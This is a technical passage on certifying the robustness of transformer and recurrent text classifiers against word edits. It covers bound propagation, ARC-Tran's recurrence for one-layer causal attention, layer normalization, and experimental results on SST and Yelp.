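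For substitutions, a verifier can still apply a limit on the number of edits at the end of its analysis. Linear relaxation gives a lower bound on the margin of the form $\sum_t a_t \cdot x_t + b$, with one term per word. The verifier can therefore find the most harmful replacement for each word separately, then count only as many of the worst ones as the limit allows. Suppose the bound is 1.2 for a four-word sentence, and the worst replacements lower it by 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. All four together would lower it to −0.2, but the worst two lower it only to 0.1, so the sentence is certified against any two replacements.

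This works for both encoders and recurrent networks, but only if each word stays in its position. If words can shift, the linear bound has to hold for several different words at each position, which widens the ranges it is based on.

### Counting the coefficient matrices

Interval bounds still take little compute in an encoder. The extra computation comes from methods that track where each value came from. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, call the underlying problem cross-position dependency.

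They divide the transformer into $m$ sub-layers, each of which is a linear map, an activation function or an operation inside attention. Every sub-layer has a vector $\Phi^{(l,i)}$ at each of $n$ positions, where $l$ is the sub-layer and $i$ the position. A backward pass bounds this vector by linear functions of the vectors in an earlier sub-layer $l'$. The lower bound, for example, is

$$\Phi^{(l,i)} \;\ge\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Lambda^{(l,i,l',k)}\, \Phi^{(l',k)} + \Delta^{(l,i,l')}.$$

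The matrix $\Lambda^{(l,i,l',k)}$ holds the coefficients that link position $i$ in sub-layer $l$ to position $k$ in sub-layer $l'$, and $\Delta$ is a constant vector. The pass moves $l'$ back one sub-layer at a time until it reaches the word embeddings.

Until the pass crosses an attention layer, it needs only the matrix for $k = i$, because the other sub-layers process each position separately. After that, it needs $n$ matrices for each position it is bounding, because attention draws on all $n$ positions. With up to $m$ choices for each of $l$ and $l'$ and $n$ choices for each of $i$ and $k$, the total is $O(m^2 n^2)$. For 30 sub-layers and 20 positions, there are 435 pairs of sub-layers and 400 pairs of positions, so there are up to 174,000 matrices for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds. If the vectors have 256 entries, each matrix has 65,536.

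Backward passes through recurrent networks also take work that grows with the square of the sentence length. But at each step, a pass carries coefficients for only one state, plus those for the words it has already processed. In an encoder, a pass carries coefficients for every position through every sub-layer below the last attention layer.

In a convolutional network with windows of three, an output depends on three values in the layer below and five in the layer below that, so most coefficients are zero. The pattern of zeros follows from the architecture, whatever the weights are. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, work out such patterns before the analysis starts and store only the blocks that can be non-zero. They tested their system, Scepter, with DeepPoly, a widely used form of linear relaxation. It was the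 only DeepPoly implementation in their tests that could complete the analysis of VGG-16, an image network with 13.6 million neurons. This shows that size alone doesn't prevent the analysis from finishing, though the bounds may still have been too loose to prove anything.

After an attention layer in an encoder, a verifier cannot omit any position's coefficients in advance. A causal mask zeroes the matrices with $k > i$, leaving 210 of the 400 position pairs in the example. The mask therefore keeps every stored prefix valid but only about halves the computation in a backward pass.

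### A forward pass through attention

Shi and colleagues reduce the computation by switching from backward to forward bound propagation at attention layers. If the attacker can change the words at only $t$ positions, the other words are constants, and every value in the network is a function of $t$ embeddings. A forward pass can express its bounds in terms of those embeddings alone.

The verifier first bounds each query, key and value in this way. It then inserts these bounds into the planes for the query–key products and adds up the products to bound each score. Whether it inserts a lower or an upper bound depends on the sign of the coefficient. It continues in the same way through the exponentials, their sum, the division and the weighted average of the values. At the end, it has a lower and an upper bound of the form

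$$\Omega^{(i)} x^{(r)} + \Theta^{(i)}$$

for the attention output at each position $i$, where $x^{(r)}$ lists the $t$ perturbed embeddings one after another.

Up to the next attention layer, the verifier uses backward passes, which stay within a single position. When a pass reaches the attention output, the verifier replaces that output with its stored bounds, which are expressed in terms of the word embeddings. The pass therefore skips all the earlier sub-layers and never has to cross attention.

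The forward passes need $O(mn)$ matrices and the backward passes $O(m^2 n)$, so the total falls from $O(m^2 n^2)$ to $O(m^2 n)$. In the example with 30 sub-layers and 20 positions, the lower bounds need at most 9,300 matrices instead of 174,000.

The comparison assumes that $t$ is small, because the forward matrices get wider with every perturbed word. Shi and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that attacks that escape notice tend to change few words. If all 20 words could vary, the 600 forward matrices would each be 20 times as wide, equivalent to 12,000 matrices for one perturbed word. The mixed method would still need far less computation than a purely backward one, but the forward passes would now make up most of its computation.

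To measure how much precision the forward passes lose, Shi and colleagues compared three versions of their verifier on models with a quarter of the usual hidden sizes. The models classified reviews from Yelp and SST, and the embedding of one word could move within an $\ell_2$ ball. The table gives the average certified radius and the computation time.

| Method | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
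|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12 s | 0.366 | 13 s |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140 s | 0.439 | 179 s |
| Mixed | 0.946 | 26 s | 0.439 | 24 s |

Using forward propagation only in attention barely changed the radius and cut the time by a factor of five to seven. Using it everywhere was faster still but reduced the radius by 37% on Yelp and 17% on SST.

### What the first transformer verifier could certify

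In their main tests, Shi and colleagues used transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads and hidden vectors of 256 numbers. For each setting, they took ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words, perturbed one position at a time and averaged the certified radius over all positions.

They also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that changed the prediction. The distance to that word is an upper bound on the true radius, since no ball containing it can be certified. The next table compares the results in the $\ell_2$ norm.

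| Data | Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from mixed method | Upper bound from search | Mixed method as share of upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
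| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

On Yelp, the certified radius with three layers was less than a sixth of the radius with one, while the nearest harmful word stayed about as far away. Most of the decline therefore probably comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile models. But the search only tries real words, and a harmful point that corresponds to no word may lie much closer. The true radius could be well below the upper bound, so the percentages may make the verifier look looser than it is.

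The radii certified with intervals shrank by two to three orders of magnitude with each added layer. They are also identical for the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, because the smallest box containing a ball of a given radius is the same for all three. These models had ordinary training, and Jia and colleagues also certified no predictions with intervals for their ordinarily trained LSTM. The interval results therefore don't establish that attention is harder to certify than recurrence.

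Shi and colleagues consider their bounds similar in quality to those for simpler feed-forward networks, where upper bounds were around ten times as large as certified radii. That comparison is fair for most of the one- and two-layer results, but for the three-layer Yelp model in the $\ell_1$ norm, the upper bound was more than 50 times as large as the certified radius.

Another experiment let two words vary at once, using sentences of at most 16 words. The average radius for one, two and three layers was 0.290, 0.078 and 0.035 on Yelp and 0.229, 0.149 and 0.083 on SST. There is no upper bound for comparison, because finding one would require trying every pair of words in the vocabulary.

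Even loose radii can carry information about a model. A small certified radius suggests that the prediction is sensitive to a word, so Shi and colleagues used the radii of a one-layer model to rank the words in 100 SST sentences. They measured a word's importance by how far its SST rating was from the neutral 2, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive).

The words with the smallest certified radii had an average importance of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the words with the largest gradients. The gap was wider for the words ranked least important, which averaged 0.01 when ranked by radius and 0.40 when ranked by gradient. A gradient describes only very small changes to a word's vector, whereas a certified radius covers a whole ball around that vector.

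### Layer normalization and the omission of BERT

All the models in these main tests used simplified layer normalization, which omits division by the standard deviation. Shi and colleagues also trained models with the standard version and with no normalization to test the effect of this change. The table shows their results for Yelp in the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Normalization | Layers | Accuracy | Certified radius | Upper bound | Share |
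|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.4 | 0.13% |
| Simplified | 1 | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.0 | 48% |
| None | 1 | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Standard | 2 | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.5 | 0.016% |
| Simplified | 2 | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.1 | 14% |
| None | 2 | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.0 | 15% |

Comparing the certified radii alone understates the effect of the division. The nearest harmful word was about 15 times as far away in the models with standard normalization as in those without the division, so the word vectors must be spread over a larger scale. As a share of the upper bound, the certified radius was several hundred times smaller with the division than without it.

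The bounds become loose because of the squares in the variance. If an entry's distance from the mean can be positive or negative, the verifier's linear lower bound on its square is zero. When the perturbation is large enough to cause this in many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation comes close to zero, where the bounds on dividing by it are loosest.

This looseness has a limit. The entries of a normalized vector have mean zero, and their squares sum to at most $d$, the number of entries. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses these facts to show that no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value before the layer applies its learned scale and shift. For the vector $(x, -x)$ in the earlier example, this bound is 1, which is exact, whereas dividing intervals gave 30. For 768 entries it is 27.7, which stops the bounds from growing indefinitely but is still far from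 tight.

Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the time, and their measurements support that judgement. The standard BERT model has twelve layers, four times as many as their deepest model, and divides by the standard deviation in every layer.

### Encoders certified by late 2026

By 2026, Liu and colleagues had used bound propagation to certify deeper encoders, with six layers. The layers of each model contain about 9 million weights, not counting the embeddings, compared with about 85 million in the twelve layers of standard BERT. The certificates still cover only single-word changes in models with simplified normalization.

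Liu and colleagues compared their optimised product bounds with the mixed method of Shi and colleagues on two graphics processors. The table gives the average time to find the largest certifiable radius on SST.

| Model | Mixed method | With optimised product bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 layers | 0.17 s | 15 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 974 s |
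| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 s | 281 s |

The mixed method took about 190 times as long with six layers as with one, so its time grew much faster than the square of the number of layers. Optimising the bounds multiplied the time by a further 65 to 97, because each round of optimisation repeats the whole propagation. With optimised bounds, certifying one word in one sentence took about 16 minutes at six layers. The extra depth didn't clearly improve accuracy on SST, which was between 82.3% and 83.2% for all four depths.

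Methods that represent products exactly have a different problem, because each multiplication increases the number of terms. Multiplying two 64-term expressions, for example, produces 4,096 terms. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, this growth prevents a layer-by-layer analysis with polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes with products of noise terms, from continuing past a single layer of a pre-trained model.

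The paper's own method replaces all the layers before the one under study with a linear approximation around the original input. For BERT-tiny, it keeps the 64 most important directions of change, shares them across all positions, and adds one remainder term per position for everything else, so the number of terms doesn't grow with depth. When all words could vary at once, the method classified between 90% and 97% of BERT-tiny's predictions as robust.

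These results are not strictly certificates, because the method estimates the approximation error from sampled inputs and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5. A search for counterexamples on 100 BERT-tiny inputs at three radii found none. The paper also derives an error bound that needs no sampling, but on a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. The perturbations were also small. The paper puts radii of 0.001 to 0.002 at 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word swap, so a ball of that radius contains no other word.

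## One-layer causal attention written as a recurrence

With a causal decoder, a verifier can reuse the computation for a beginning that several inputs share, but ARC also needs a state of fixed size, like an LSTM's. Attention at the last position instead uses the keys and values of all the earlier words.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) shows that one layer of causal attention can also work with a fixed-size state. The paper's verifier, ARC-Tran, uses this state to extend ARC's table to a small decoder.

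### Why storing every key and value fails

The obvious way to apply ARC to a decoder is to store boxes in each table entry for the query, key and value of every word read so far. The entries then grow with the sentence, so the table needs more memory than an LSTM's by a factor proportional to the sentence length.

The list also does not enforce the limit on edits. For example, if the sentence is "A B", and "a" may replace "A" and "b" may replace "B", the table entry for exactly one substitution should cover "A b" and "a B". Merging their keys position by position gives one box around the keys of "A" and "a" and another around the keys of "B" and "b". Together, these boxes also allow "a b", which has two substitutions.

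In a longer sentence, the limit stops having any effect. If each of 20 words has one synonym, only 20 sentences have exactly one substitution, but the box at every position in the merged list contains both the word and its synonym, so the list covers all 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, about a million.

Suppose every original word has the value 0, every synonym has the value 1, and attention weights all 20 words equally. One substitution then always produces an output of 1/20, or 0.05. But from the merged list, a verifier can conclude only that the output lies between 0 and 1.

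ARC doesn't have this problem with an LSTM, because it builds the entry for one substitution in "A B" from two separate cases. Either the network has read "A" and now reads "b", or it has read "a" and now reads "B". It never reads "b" after "a", so the method doesn't have to cover the state for "a b", though the resulting box might still contain it.

Zhang and colleagues considered making ARC remember the last $k$ edits instead of only the latest one. This would multiply the running time by about $L^{k-1}$ for a sentence of $L$ words, which is a factor of 400 for 20 words and $k = 3$. Instead, they looked for a way to compute attention from the previous state alone.

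### A running sum and a running output

Let $s_i = q_n \cdot k_i$ be the score between the query at the last position, $n$, and the key of word $i$. The usual division by $\sqrt{d}$ can be included in the query. The recurrence keeps two quantities:

$$g_1 = s_1, \qquad g_i = \ln\left(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\right),$$

$$f_1 = v_1, \qquad f_i = \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})\, v_i + \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)\, f_{i-1}.$$

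The number $g_i$ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator over the first $i$ words, and $f_i$ is the attention output over those words. At each step, the output becomes a weighted average of the new value and the old output. The two weights sum to one because $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$ for every $x$.

Suppose three words have scores 0, ln 2 and ln 3 and values 6, 3 and 2.

| Word | Score | Value | $g_i$ | Weight on the new value | $f_i$ |
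|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | – | 6 |
| 2 | ln 2 | 3 | ln 3 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 3 | ln 3 | 2 | ln 6 | 1/2 | 3 |

The exponentials of the scores are 1, 2 and 3. At the second word, the new exponential is 2 and the sum so far is 1, so the new value gets two thirds of the weight and the output is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4. At the third word, the new exponential and the sum so far are both 3, so the output is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. Computing the softmax directly gives weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 and the same output, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

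The proof that this always works uses induction twice. The first claim is that

$$e^{g_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{i} e^{s_j}.$$

It holds for $i = 1$ by definition, and each step adds $e^{s_i}$ to the sum. The second claim is that $f_i$ equals softmax attention over the first $i$ words. This is also true for $i = 1$, where the only word has weight 1. For later words, the definition of the sigmoid gives

$$\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{g_i}}, \qquad \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i) = \frac{e^{g_{i-1}}}{e^{g_i}}.$$

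Substituting these weights into the recurrence gives

$$f_i = \frac{e^{s_i} v_i + e^{g_{i-1}} f_{i-1}}{e^{g_i}}.$$

If the claim holds for $i - 1$, then $e^{g_{i-1}} f_{i-1}$ is the sum of $e^{s_j} v_j$ over the first $i - 1$ words. Adding $e^{s_i} v_i$ and dividing by $e^{g_i}$ gives softmax attention over the first $i$ words. At $i = n$, this is the attention layer's output at the last position.

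A program shouldn't compute $g_i$ exactly as written, because the exponential of a large score can exceed the largest number that a computer can store. Zhang and colleagues use the equivalent form

$$g_i = \max(g_{i-1}, s_i) + \ln\left(1 + e^{-|g_{i-1} - s_i|}\right).$$

The two recurrent layers in the paper's title are $g$ and $f$. In his dissertation, Zhang instead describes them as two recurrent networks that interact in parallel. Both descriptions fit because $f_i$ depends on $g_{i-1}$ but not on $g_i$, so a program can update the two at the same time. For a head with 64-dimensional values, the state has 65 numbers, however long the sentence is.

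Running sums of this kind are also common outside verification. FlashAttention, a method for computing attention quickly on graphics processors, goes through the keys with a running maximum, a running sum of exponentials and a running output. Alexandridis, Titopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *FLASH-D*, rewrote it to simplify the hardware and arrived at the same weighted average. They compute the weight on the new value, $w_i$, from the previous weight:

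$$w_i = \sigma(s_i - s_{i-1} + \ln w_{i-1}).$$

This matches ARC-Tran's weight, because $\ln w_{i-1} = s_{i-1} - g_{i-1}$.

Both $g$ and $f$ depend on the last query from the first step onwards, so the state can be used only for that query. For ARC-Tran's table, the verifier therefore needs, before it starts, bounds on the last query that cover every last word and sentence length the edits allow. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) uses a Taylor series to derive a different recurrence, but it requires a sum of infinitely many recurrent networks.

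### The recurrence in the edit table

With the recurrence, each entry in ARC's table stores a box for $g$ and $f$ instead of a list of keys and values, and edits update this box just as they update the box for an LSTM's state.

In the example with 20 equally weighted words, the weight on the new value at word $i$ is $1/i$. Consider the entry for exactly one substitution. If word $i$ is the one replaced, the old output is 0 and the new value is 1, so the new output is $1/i$. If the substitution came earlier, the old output is $1/(i-1)$ and the new value is 0, so the new output is

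$$\frac{i-1}{i} \cdot \frac{1}{i-1} = \frac{1}{i}.$$

Merging the two cases therefore loses no precision, and after 20 words the table gives exactly 0.05. With unequal scores, the two cases usually give different outputs, so merging them loosens the bound somewhat, but the table still records the number of substitutions.

### Correcting the positions of shifted words

Attention alone doesn't distinguish between different orders of the same earlier words. Transformers therefore commonly add an encoding $p_j$ of position $j$ to the embedding $t_j$ of the $j$-th word, so the network receives $t_j + p_j$. Deleting or duplicating a word changes the encoding added to each later word's embedding.

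Deleting "to" from "to the" moves "the" to the first position, so the network receives $t_2 + p_1$. If ARC used the inputs of the original sentence, it would process $t_2 + p_2$ instead. The computed box might then not contain the state that the network reaches, which could invalidate the certificate.

ARC-Tran solves this by keeping words and positions separate until it needs them. For the $j$-th original word at position $i$ of the edited sentence, it uses

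$$e_{i,j} = t_j + p_i.$$

ARC already records both numbers for each entry. For "to the" with one deletion, the entry covers two possible states, one from reading "to" as $t_1 + p_1$ and the other from reading "the" as $t_2 + p_1$. If an edit duplicates "to" in "to the movie", the inputs are $t_1 + p_1$, $t_1 + p_2$, $t_2 + p_3$ and $t_3 + p_4$. If an edit substitutes a synonym, the synonym's embedding replaces $t_j$.

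### Bounding one step with intervals

Interval arithmetic bounds $g_i$ well because $g_i$ increases with both $g_{i-1}$ and $s_i$. A verifier can compute its lower bound from their lower bounds and its upper bound from their upper bounds. The output $f_i$ is harder to bound because interval arithmetic treats its two weights as independent, although they always sum to one.

Suppose the old output lies in [10, 11], the new value in [12, 13] and the weight on the new value in [0.2, 0.7]. The two weights sum to 1, so the weight on the old output lies in [0.3, 0.8]. Bounding the two products separately allows weights of 0.7 and 0.8 at once, which sum to 1.5. The computed range is therefore 5.4 to 17.9, although any weighted average of the old output and the new value must lie between 10 and 13.

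ARC-Tran rewrites the step in two ways so that only one weight appears in each:

$$f_i = f_{i-1} + \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})(v_i - f_{i-1}),$$

$$f_i = v_i + \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)(f_{i-1} - v_i).$$

Both formulas give sound bounds, so the true output must lie in both intervals. ARC-Tran keeps their intersection, which in the example is much closer to the true range.

| Calculation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
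|---|---|---|
| Two separate products | 5.4 | 17.9 |
| Starting from the old output | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| Starting from the new value | 9.6 | 12.7 |
| Intersection | 10.2 | 12.7 |
| True range for independent inputs | 10.4 | 12.4 |

The remaining looseness comes from each formula using one quantity twice. If the new value is known exactly, the formula that starts from it gives the exact range. The new value is often known exactly in ARC-Tran's table, since an unedited word at a given position has only one value vector. The value of a replaced word is known less precisely because a single box covers all its synonyms.

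The rewritten formulas can also be worse than the original one. Suppose every word's value ranges over [0, 1] and all words have equal, known weights. The separate products give the exact range, [0, 1], at every step. The intersection widens by one unit per word, reaching a width of 20 after 20 words.

A verifier could avoid this by computing the exact range of the output for independent inputs. The output rises with both the old output and the new value, and it is linear in the weight. To get the lower bound, the verifier therefore sets the old output and the new value to their lower bounds, computes the result at the smallest and largest weights, and takes the smaller result. For the upper bound, it uses their upper bounds and takes the larger result.

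The old output, the new value and the weight are not fully independent, since changing a word alters both its score and its value. Zonotopes could keep some of these dependencies, and Zhang and colleagues consider them a promising replacement for intervals because the two weights always sum to one.

### An exact method for a single head

Ataei uses the softmax's running sums differently, to find the exact worst case for a single head with a fixed query. Suppose the output along one direction is a weighted average of numbers $v_j$. It exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

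$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j - \lambda) > 0.$$

For the three words in the earlier example, the sum is $(6 - \lambda) + 2(3 - \lambda) + 3(2 - \lambda) = 18 - 6\lambda$. It is zero at λ = 3, which is the head's output.

Each word contributes its own term, so for a given λ a verifier can choose the most harmful replacement for each word separately. The worst output is the value of λ at which the largest possible sum is zero. If the second word can be replaced by one with score 0 and value 9, the sum becomes $(6 - \lambda) + (9 - \lambda) + 3(2 - \lambda) = 21 - 5\lambda$, and the output rises to 4.2.

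An edit table could extend this method to deletions, duplications and limits on the number of edits. For each λ, an entry would store the largest sum so far instead of a box, so merging entries would not loosen the bound. But the answer would be exact only for one head in one direction. ARC-Tran's classifier has two heads and further layers after the attention, so a verifier would still have to bound how their outputs combine.

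### Results on film reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested a decoder with one attention layer and two heads on SST2, which they had also used to test ARC. Two fully connected layers turned the state at the last position into a prediction. An attacker could duplicate up to two words and replace up to two words with synonyms.

The tests of ARC-Tran compared the same four kinds of training as ARC's tests, with ARC-Tran in place of ARC, and used ARC-Tran to certify all four versions.

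| Training | Certified accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.06% | 63.32% | 79.90% |
| Random edits | 8.95% | 67.33% | 80.51% |
| HotFlip | 14.22% | 71.22% | 79.79% |
| ARC-Tran | 64.80% | 72.71% | 79.19% |

The normally trained model was robust on 63% of the test sentences, but ARC-Tran could certify only about one in seven of these. After ARC-Tran training, ARC-Tran could certify 89% of the sentences on which the model was robust. Accuracy on unaltered sentences was 0.7 points lower than with normal training.

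Training on HotFlip attacks made the model almost as robust as ARC-Tran training did. Its exhaustive accuracy was only 1.5 points lower, which could come from chance variation between training runs. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so the size of that variation is unknown. The difference in certified accuracy is over 50 points, far too large for chance variation to explain. The main benefit of ARC-Tran training here was therefore that it made the model's robustness provable.

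### Limits of the prototype

The experiment covers one layer, one dataset and two kinds of edit. Duplications shift later words, so they test the position correction, but the prototype doesn't implement deletions. The model also has no layer normalization, and Zhang and colleagues left bounds for it to future work.

The recurrence is also slower because it processes words one after another, whereas a graphics processor normally computes the attention scores for all words at once through matrix multiplication. This slows down both certification and training, since ARC-Tran computes the bounds repeatedly during training.

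Attention can also be computed in other orders. *ELSA* (2026), a method for faster vision transformers, summarises each block of positions by its maximum score, its sum of exponentials and its weighted sum of values. These summaries can be combined in any grouping. In the earlier example, ignoring the maximum, the first word has a sum of 1 and a weighted sum of 6, while the other two together have 5 and 12. Adding them gives 6 and 18, and 18/6 is again 3. For 1,024 positions, combining blocks in pairs takes about 10 rounds, compared with 1,023 sequential steps.

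ARC-Tran might be able to use the same idea, but its table also tracks edits, so it would need a separate summary for each combination of edits a block could contain. Each summary would have to cover the different positions at which the block could start.

In his dissertation, Zhang calls the method preliminary work and lists layer normalization and zonotopes as next steps. No version with either extension appears to have been published. Later work on length-changing edits has instead used randomized smoothing. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies text classifiers against any combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a total number of edits, but each certificate holds only with a chosen probability. *AdaptDel* (2025) also gives statistical certificates for such edits, using only random deletions to smooth the classifier. *AdaptDel* applies to sequence classifiers in general, so it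 doesn't need a recurrence, but its guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

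## Where the likeness between decoders and recurrent networks ends

In the ARC-Tran paper, Zhang and colleagues prove that a causal decoder is equivalent to a recurrent network for a single layer and a single query. Practical decoders have many of both, so the proof does not establish that they are recurrent networks or that methods for certifying recurrent networks carry over to them. The argument against extending the result to practical decoders relies mostly on deductions from the attention formula, not on published theorems.

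### The state depends on the last word

The state in ARC-Tran's recurrence summarises the earlier words for the last word's query only, so the state after "to the" depends on whether the last word is "movie" or "film". An LSTM's state after "to the" is the same in both cases.

Suppose queries, keys and values are single numbers. One prefix has keys 0 and 1 and values 0 and 6, and another has keys 1 and 0 and the same values. For a query of 0, every score is 0, so both prefixes have the state $g = \ln 2$ and $f = 3$. For a query of $\ln 2$, the first prefix gives an output of 4 and the second an output of 2. The state for one query therefore doesn't determine the output for another.

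If an attacker can edit the last word, the query is uncertain from the first step. A verifier can fill in the table once for each possible query, or once with bounds that cover all of them. Suppose the earlier words have keys 1 and 2 and values 0 and 10, and the last word's query is either 1 or 2. The table shows the attention output over the two earlier words.

| Calculation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
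|---|---|---|
| Two runs, one per query | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| One run with the query in [1, 2] | 5.0 | 9.5 |

The single run gives bounds three times as wide because it allows a query of 2 in the first word's score and a query of 1 in the second word's score at the same time. A zonotope could avoid this loss by storing the query as one shared quantity.

A separate run for each possible query is more precise but multiplies the computation. Suppose a 20-word sentence has five synonyms per word, and two duplications and two substitutions are allowed. The last word can be the original or any of its five synonyms, at position 20, 21 or 22, which makes 18 possible queries. Appending a fixed marker to every input would leave only the position uncertain. In a deeper model, this helps only in the first layer, because after that layer the marker's vector depends on the whole text.

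### A one-layer encoder has the same recurrence

The derivation of the recurrence does not use the causal mask. It works for any list of scores and values, so the recurrence also gives the attention output at any one position of an encoder, as long as the program goes through all the words using that position's query.

At the last position, a causal decoder attends to every word, just as an encoder does. If a one-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder have the same weights and both predict from the last position, they compute the same function, so any certificate for one also holds for the other.

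Encoders such as BERT usually predict from a marker at the start of the input. No edit to the text changes the marker or its position, so in a one-layer model the query is known exactly, which makes it easier to handle than in a decoder. A verifier could use this exact query to fill in ARC-Tran's table.

Zhang's dissertation argues that loop-like dependencies rule out ARC's dynamic program for bidirectional transformers. This is true from the second layer onwards, but not for a single layer whose output is read at one position. ARC-Tran's results for one layer are therefore not evidence that causal masking makes certification easier.

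The mask starts to matter in the second layer. Unlike an encoder, a decoder with two or more layers can reuse every lower-layer vector it computed for a shared beginning, as the four-token example showed.

### A second layer needs every earlier word

Reusable vectors still don't amount to a fixed-size state. Consider a decoder with two layers and three words, and write $\mathrm{Att}(q;\, 1..i)$ for first-layer attention with query $q$ over words 1 to $i$. The first layer computes

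$$o_1 = \mathrm{Att}(q_1;\, 1), \qquad o_2 = \mathrm{Att}(q_2;\, 1..2), \qquad o_3 = \mathrm{Att}(q_3;\, 1..3).$$

The second layer computes a new key $k'_i$ and value $v'_i$ from each $o_i$. To get its output at the third position, it computes a new query from $o_3$ and compares that query with all three new keys.

A one-layer model whose output is read at the last position needs only $o_3$, so one run of the recurrence is enough. The two-layer model also needs $o_1$ and $o_2$, which have their own queries. If a verifier has bounds on all the queries in advance, it can run the recurrence for every position at once, but the number of runs grows with the length of the sentence. If the bounds on each query become available only when the verifier reaches that word, it has to keep the earlier keys and values.

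| Words read | First layer keeps | Second layer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $k_1, v_1$ | $k'_1, v'_1$ |
| 2 | $k_1, v_1, k_2, v_2$ | $k'_1, v'_1, k'_2, v'_2$ |
| 3 | $k_1, v_1, k_2, v_2, k_3, v_3$ | $k'_1, v'_1, k'_2, v'_2, k'_3, v'_3$ |

The second layer's query is also harder to bound in advance. It depends on $o_3$, which depends on all three words, so it is no longer fixed when the last word is unedited.

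Programs that generate text store the lists in this table as the key–value cache, so that they don't have to recompute earlier positions for each new token. With the cache as its state, a causal decoder of any depth fits the general pattern $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. But each step makes the state longer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so its cache gains 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token. An LSTM with 300 units carries 600 numbers, however long the text is.

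In *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, Tiezzi, Casoni and colleagues (2024) class standard transformers as stateless because these models don't build up and revise a summary of the sequence so far. The cache is a kind of state, but it accumulates the past without summarising it. For ARC's table, this means that a merged list of boxes again fails to enforce the limit on the number of edits, a problem that ARC-Tran's recurrence solved in one layer.

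No recurrence of fixed size can exactly replace the cache in every decoder, because a state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ beginnings of a text. If the LSTM stores its 600 numbers in 16 bits each, its state has 9,600 bits. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the LSTM can't give every text of more than 615 words its own state. A decoder's cache grows with the text, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

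The argument doesn't rule out a fixed-size over-approximation, and a particular classifier may depend on very little of the earlier input. It is an open question whether bounds from such an over-approximation would be tight enough to certify anything.

### Linear attention keeps a state for every query

Some sequence models keep a fixed-size state at every depth by design. Linear attention replaces the exponential of each score by a product of features, $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where φ maps a vector to non-negative numbers. With a causal mask, the output at position $i$ is

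$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)}.$$

Neither sum contains the query, so the model can update both at each token and use them for any later query. With 64 features and 64-dimensional values, the two sums hold 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 numbers.

The two beginnings that had the same state under softmax attention now have different states. Suppose φ maps the keys 0 and 1 to (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the queries 0 and ln 2 to the same two vectors. These choices reproduce the softmax weights in that example. The first sum is (6, 6) for one beginning and (6, 0) for the other, and the second sum is (2, 1) for both. The first query again gives 3 for both beginnings, and the second query gives 12/3 = 4 and 6/3 = 2, respectively.

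The operations are still difficult for bound propagation, however. Each update multiplies an uncertain feature by an uncertain value, and each output multiplies an uncertain query by an uncertain state and then divides by an uncertain sum. Suppose there is one feature, so that the query cancels, and that this feature lies in [1, 2] and the value in [0, 1] for each of 20 words. The numerator can be as high as 40 and the denominator as low as 20, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 on the output, although a weighted average of the values can't exceed 1. The number of products does grow only linearly with the length of the text, compared with quadratically for softmax attention over all positions.

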